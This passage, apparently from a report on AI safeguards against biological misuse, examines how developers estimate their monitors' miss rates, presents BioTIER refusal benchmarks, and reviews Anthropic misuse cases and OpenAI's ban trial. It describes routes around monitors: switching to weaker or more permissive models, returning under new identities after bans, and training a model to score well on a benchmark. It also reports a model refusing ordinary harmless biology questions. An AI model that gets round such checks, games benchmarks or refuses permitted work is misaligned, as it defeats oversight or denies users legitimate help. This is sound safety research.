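Experts' labeling mistakes also affect the estimate more than usual. In the smallest audit, each conversation represents about 1,000 others, so wrongly labeling one harmless conversation as dangerous would add about 1,000 misses that never happened. Experts disagree about dual-use answers often enough for this to be a problem.

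### Looking where misses are likely

The last row of the table shows how much a developer gains by searching only the conversations about technical biology. It assumes that these make up 1% of the traffic and include all the dangerous conversations. After the monitor has flagged its 10,100 conversations, about 90,000 biology conversations remain, and reading 10,000 of them is slightly more informative than reading a million from the whole service.

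The audit's weak point is the step that selects conversations about biology. If the developer selects them with the monitor's own topical classifier, the audit can't find a dangerous conversation that the classifier misclassified as another topic. A separate classifier would be better, though it could miss some of the same conversations.

A developer could also read the unflagged conversations that scored just below the monitor's threshold. This works if the dangerous conversations the monitor misses still score higher than most harmless ones. Conversations with borderline dual-use answers probably do. But a protein sequence that the monitor can't interpret might score close to zero, and the audit would then miss it too. If a reasoning monitor returns a category instead of a score, the developer could concentrate on the conversations it classed as low-risk dual use.

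Combining the two kinds of sample avoids relying entirely on the monitor's scores. Each miss that the experts find then counts in proportion to how unlikely they were to read it:

estimated misses = sum, over the misses found, of 1 / chance of reading that conversation

Suppose the experts read all 5,000 of the highest-scoring unflagged conversations and 5,000 chosen at random from the rest. They find four misses in the first group and one in the second. Each miss in the first group counts once, because the experts were certain to read it. The miss in the second group counts about 2,000 times, because the experts had only a one in 2,000 chance of reading it. The estimate is therefore about 2,000 misses, but it would have been four if the random sample had not included that one conversation. So the high-scoring sample is a good way to find mistakes to fix, but it does little to narrow the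 estimate of how many remain.

Developers can measure a monitor's recall after release, even though real attacks are rare, by inserting known test cases. If a developer sends 300 dangerous conversations through the live service and the monitor catches 290, its recall on them is 96.7%. Because the conversations pass through the actual product, this also reveals faults that a replay test can't, such as a block that comes too late or a product that nobody connected to the monitor.

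The live model may refuse a test request, leaving no dangerous answer for the monitor to catch. The developer would then have to insert saved answers or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse. The result also applies to real attackers only if the inserted conversations resemble theirs. Conversations taken from old red-team campaigns will have the same gaps in language, format and subject as the original tests.

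For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also planned to look for attacks that its monitors missed by watching social media, paying selected researchers for universal jailbreaks and searching its own biology traffic. This should find jailbreaks that people publish or sell to the company. These methods can't provide a miss rate, because they are unlikely to count jailbreaks that people keep to themselves.

### Sending the same prompts to the finished product

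SecureBio's BioTIER does something similar to inserting test cases, but from outside. Experts agreed on the labels in advance, and SecureBio sends the prompts to the products that developers offer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes three tiers of risk:

| Tier | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: the narrow, highest-risk topics | 249 | No ordinary user |
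| Biomedical dual-use research of concern: legitimate research that someone could misuse | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some close to the boundary | 144 | Everyone |

A product gets one score for the share of the first 398 prompts it refuses and another for the share of the last 144 it answers. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times. They counted a refusal if the developer's filter blocked the exchange or the model declined, so the score measures the whole system and not just the monitor.

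In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of BioTIER's high-risk prompts and answered 99% of the safe ones. BioTIER counted a general answer as a refusal if it left out what the user had asked for, so OpenAI's preference for general answers to dual-use questions explains less of this result than it might seem to. If "high-risk" covers both upper tiers, as in the paper's main score, Sol gave what the user had asked for on about 135 of the 398 prompts. BioTIER doesn't measure whether those answers were correct or would help anyone build a weapon.

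Several published tests of OpenAI's models look comparable but had different safeguards running:

| Test | Model's own refusals | Developer's filters |
|---|---|---|
| SecureBio's pre-release tests of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Not stated | Off |
| SecureBio's pre-release capability tests of Sol | On in the launch candidate, removed in another variant | Off |
| BioTIER on Sol, after its limited release | On | Probably on |
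| OpenAI's 94.3% for Sol's safe responses to severe prompts | On | Not counted |
| OpenAI's 94.8% recall for the GPT-5.6 monitor | Not counted | On |

The third row is marked "probably" because SecureBio doesn't state that the filters were active. They probably were, since SecureBio presented the test as an assessment of Sol's safeguards and ran it on the released model, and it said explicitly that the filters were off for the earlier capability tests. If they were also off for BioTIER, the 66% would measure only the model's own refusals, not the monitor.

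A high average on BioTIER can also hide a serious gap. The four models with the best refusal scores, all from Anthropic, refused 94–96% of the high-risk prompts. But 42–45% of the prompts they wrongly answered came from a single theme in the highest-risk tier, and they answered up to 83% of the prompts in that theme. Most of the 52 models in the study answered every prompt in it. Marshall and colleagues withheld the theme's name.

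BioTIER tests only single questions in English, without jailbreaks, so a good score doesn't show how well a product would withstand a determined attacker. Developers can also use the benchmark before releasing a model, so they could train the model to score well on it. SecureBio has withheld some prompts to detect this. Several AI companies helped fund the benchmark's development, although according to the paper, funders had no say in its prompts, methods or analysis.

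### The same model a few weeks later

BioTIER is most useful when SecureBio repeats it, because the prompts and the grading stay the same. Marshall and colleagues tested four leading models again on 2 July 2026, a few weeks after the first run:

| Model | High-risk prompts refused in May | High-risk prompts refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
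| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |

Claude's score barely changed, which suggests that the benchmark gives stable results when the product stays the same and that the other three changes are too large to be noise. All four models' scores on harmless prompts changed by no more than about two percentage points.

These changes can change whether OpenAI's new product looks safer than its old one. Sol's 66% is slightly worse than GPT-5.5's score in May but about 14 points better than GPT-5.5's score in July.

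Gemini's result shows why the whole system's score is a poor guide to the monitor's contribution. In May, all of Gemini's refusals came from the model. In July, nearly all of them were blocks by a filter outside the model. The filter was therefore stopping close to 73% of the benchmark's high-risk prompts, but the product's score rose by only 28 points. Presumably the model would have refused many of those prompts anyway.

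SecureBio began running BioTIER regularly in October, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) covers the first month. Most models were steady, but two changed. Grok 4.7 refused 88.5% of the high-risk prompts in early October and about 80% a month later, so it answered about 34 more of them. Claude Opus 5.5 kept refusing about 99%, but the share of harmless prompts it answered rose from 37.3% on 29 October to 56.7% on 5 November. SecureBio traced both changes to blocks outside the model, which means the safeguards changed on products that people were already using.

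The change was a clear improvement for Opus 5.5. Of the 144 prompts in the harmless tier, 60 are deliberately close to the boundary and the other 84 cover subjects such as immunology and cell biology. In October, Opus 5.5 failed to answer about 90 prompts. Even if those included all 60 borderline ones, the other 30 or so were ordinary biology questions. In November it failed to answer about 62, nearly all of which could have been borderline.

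On 9 November, four days after SecureBio measured the higher score, Anthropic said it had continued to reduce false positives. Outsiders can rarely see a change like this, because system cards describe a product around the time of its launch. A model's name doesn't reliably identify the version either. OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August but kept the July version in two of its products, Codex and Work, so "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either.

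Repeated testing still needs a standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (June 2026) concludes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards are effective or to compare them across models and deployments.

### Five cases from real traffic

Developers can also look at what real users did. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

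| Subject | What Anthropic's classifiers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes | Blocked the request | The block led to an investigation, which uncovered a service used by dozens of life scientists |
| Bird flu | Kept the high-risk work off the stronger models | A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with weaker models over several weeks |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Allowed it | A user drafted a whole grant application with Claude Opus 5 in about an hour |
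| Venoms | Largely allowed it | Anthropic banned the account for breaking its rules on location |
| Toxins | Largely allowed it | Anthropic banned the account, also for breaking its rules on location |

Neither one in five nor two in five is a sound estimate of the classifiers' recall, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and illustrating different problems, and it says they aren't typical of misuse. The sample also leaves out anyone whom neither the classifiers nor the investigators noticed, and those misses matter most for recall.

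Anthropic doesn't consider the last three cases misses either. Its classifiers are meant to keep novices from information about known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, while these users were trained researchers whose work also had medical uses. The poxvirus application, for example, aimed to weaken a virus. A recall test that followed Anthropic's policy would label such conversations harmless, so letting them through would not lower the classifiers' score. Yet Anthropic thought these conversations concerning enough to include in a report on misuse. This is strong evidence that a monitor can score well on its developer's test and still let through work that worries the developer.

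Anthropic's explanation is that a classifier can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so it can't permit all the beneficial uses while preventing all the harmful ones. The company adds that sophisticated users can make dangerous work look beneficial. It concludes that it needs information about accounts and institutions and has to keep some records of conversations. Audits need those records too, because nobody can search for misses in text that the company hasn't stored.

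The bird flu case also shows that a recall figure for a company's best-protected model doesn't describe what a user can get from the company's full range of models. The researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5, both of which had weaker safeguards because Anthropic considered them less capable. Anthropic judged that they gave limited help, mostly with analysing data, planning studies and editing. BioTIER had found the same difference in testing outside Anthropic. Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1% of the high-risk prompts and Sonnet 4 refused 28.1%, while Anthropic's strongest models refused more than 90%.

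The operator of the service in the chikungunya case went further and had other companies' more permissive models handle requests that Claude would refuse. Many such models are available. In the BioTIER study, for example, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts. A monitor can therefore block a request as its developer intended and only briefly delay the user, who can switch to another model.

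Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 separate projects, most of them everyday civilian research but some with clear potential for misuse. Because the search selected activity by who the users were, not by what the classifiers had flagged, it could have provided a rough estimate of how often the classifiers miss misuse. However, Anthropic didn't publish how many of the worrying projects its classifiers had already flagged, or how much traffic it searched. Any estimate would also apply only to users it could connect to those institutions.

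### Do bans work?

If a monitor misses some dangerous conversations, the developer can still stop the user by closing the account. OpenAI ran the main published test of this, a two-day trial with ChatGPT agent. Every active red teamer reached the human review queue, and staff banned them all.

The perfect score is for flagging people, which is much easier than flagging every dangerous conversation. Suppose each red teamer held 20 dangerous conversations and the system flagged only one in five. If the flags were independent, it would still flag each person at least once 99% of the time. A monitor that misses most dangerous conversations could therefore have produced the trial's result if its users were persistent. OpenAI expects real attackers to be persistent too, but over weeks or months, and someone who sends one careful request a week gives the reviewers much less evidence.

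OpenAI didn't say how many red teamers were active, but its expert campaign for the product had 16 participants. If all of them took part in the trial, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of such people that the system catches is 79% to 100%. OpenAI also didn't report how quickly its staff acted or whether they knew that the accounts belonged to testers. Speed matters because OpenAI argues that it will find misusers before they can do severe harm.

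The trial ended when the accounts were banned, but a real attacker can return after a ban. In May 2026 Anthropic banned every account it had linked to the service in the chikungunya case, worked with partners to shut down the networks behind it, and alerted other AI companies and governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks they were developing the service again under new identities and using Claude to help edit the results of the chikungunya research.
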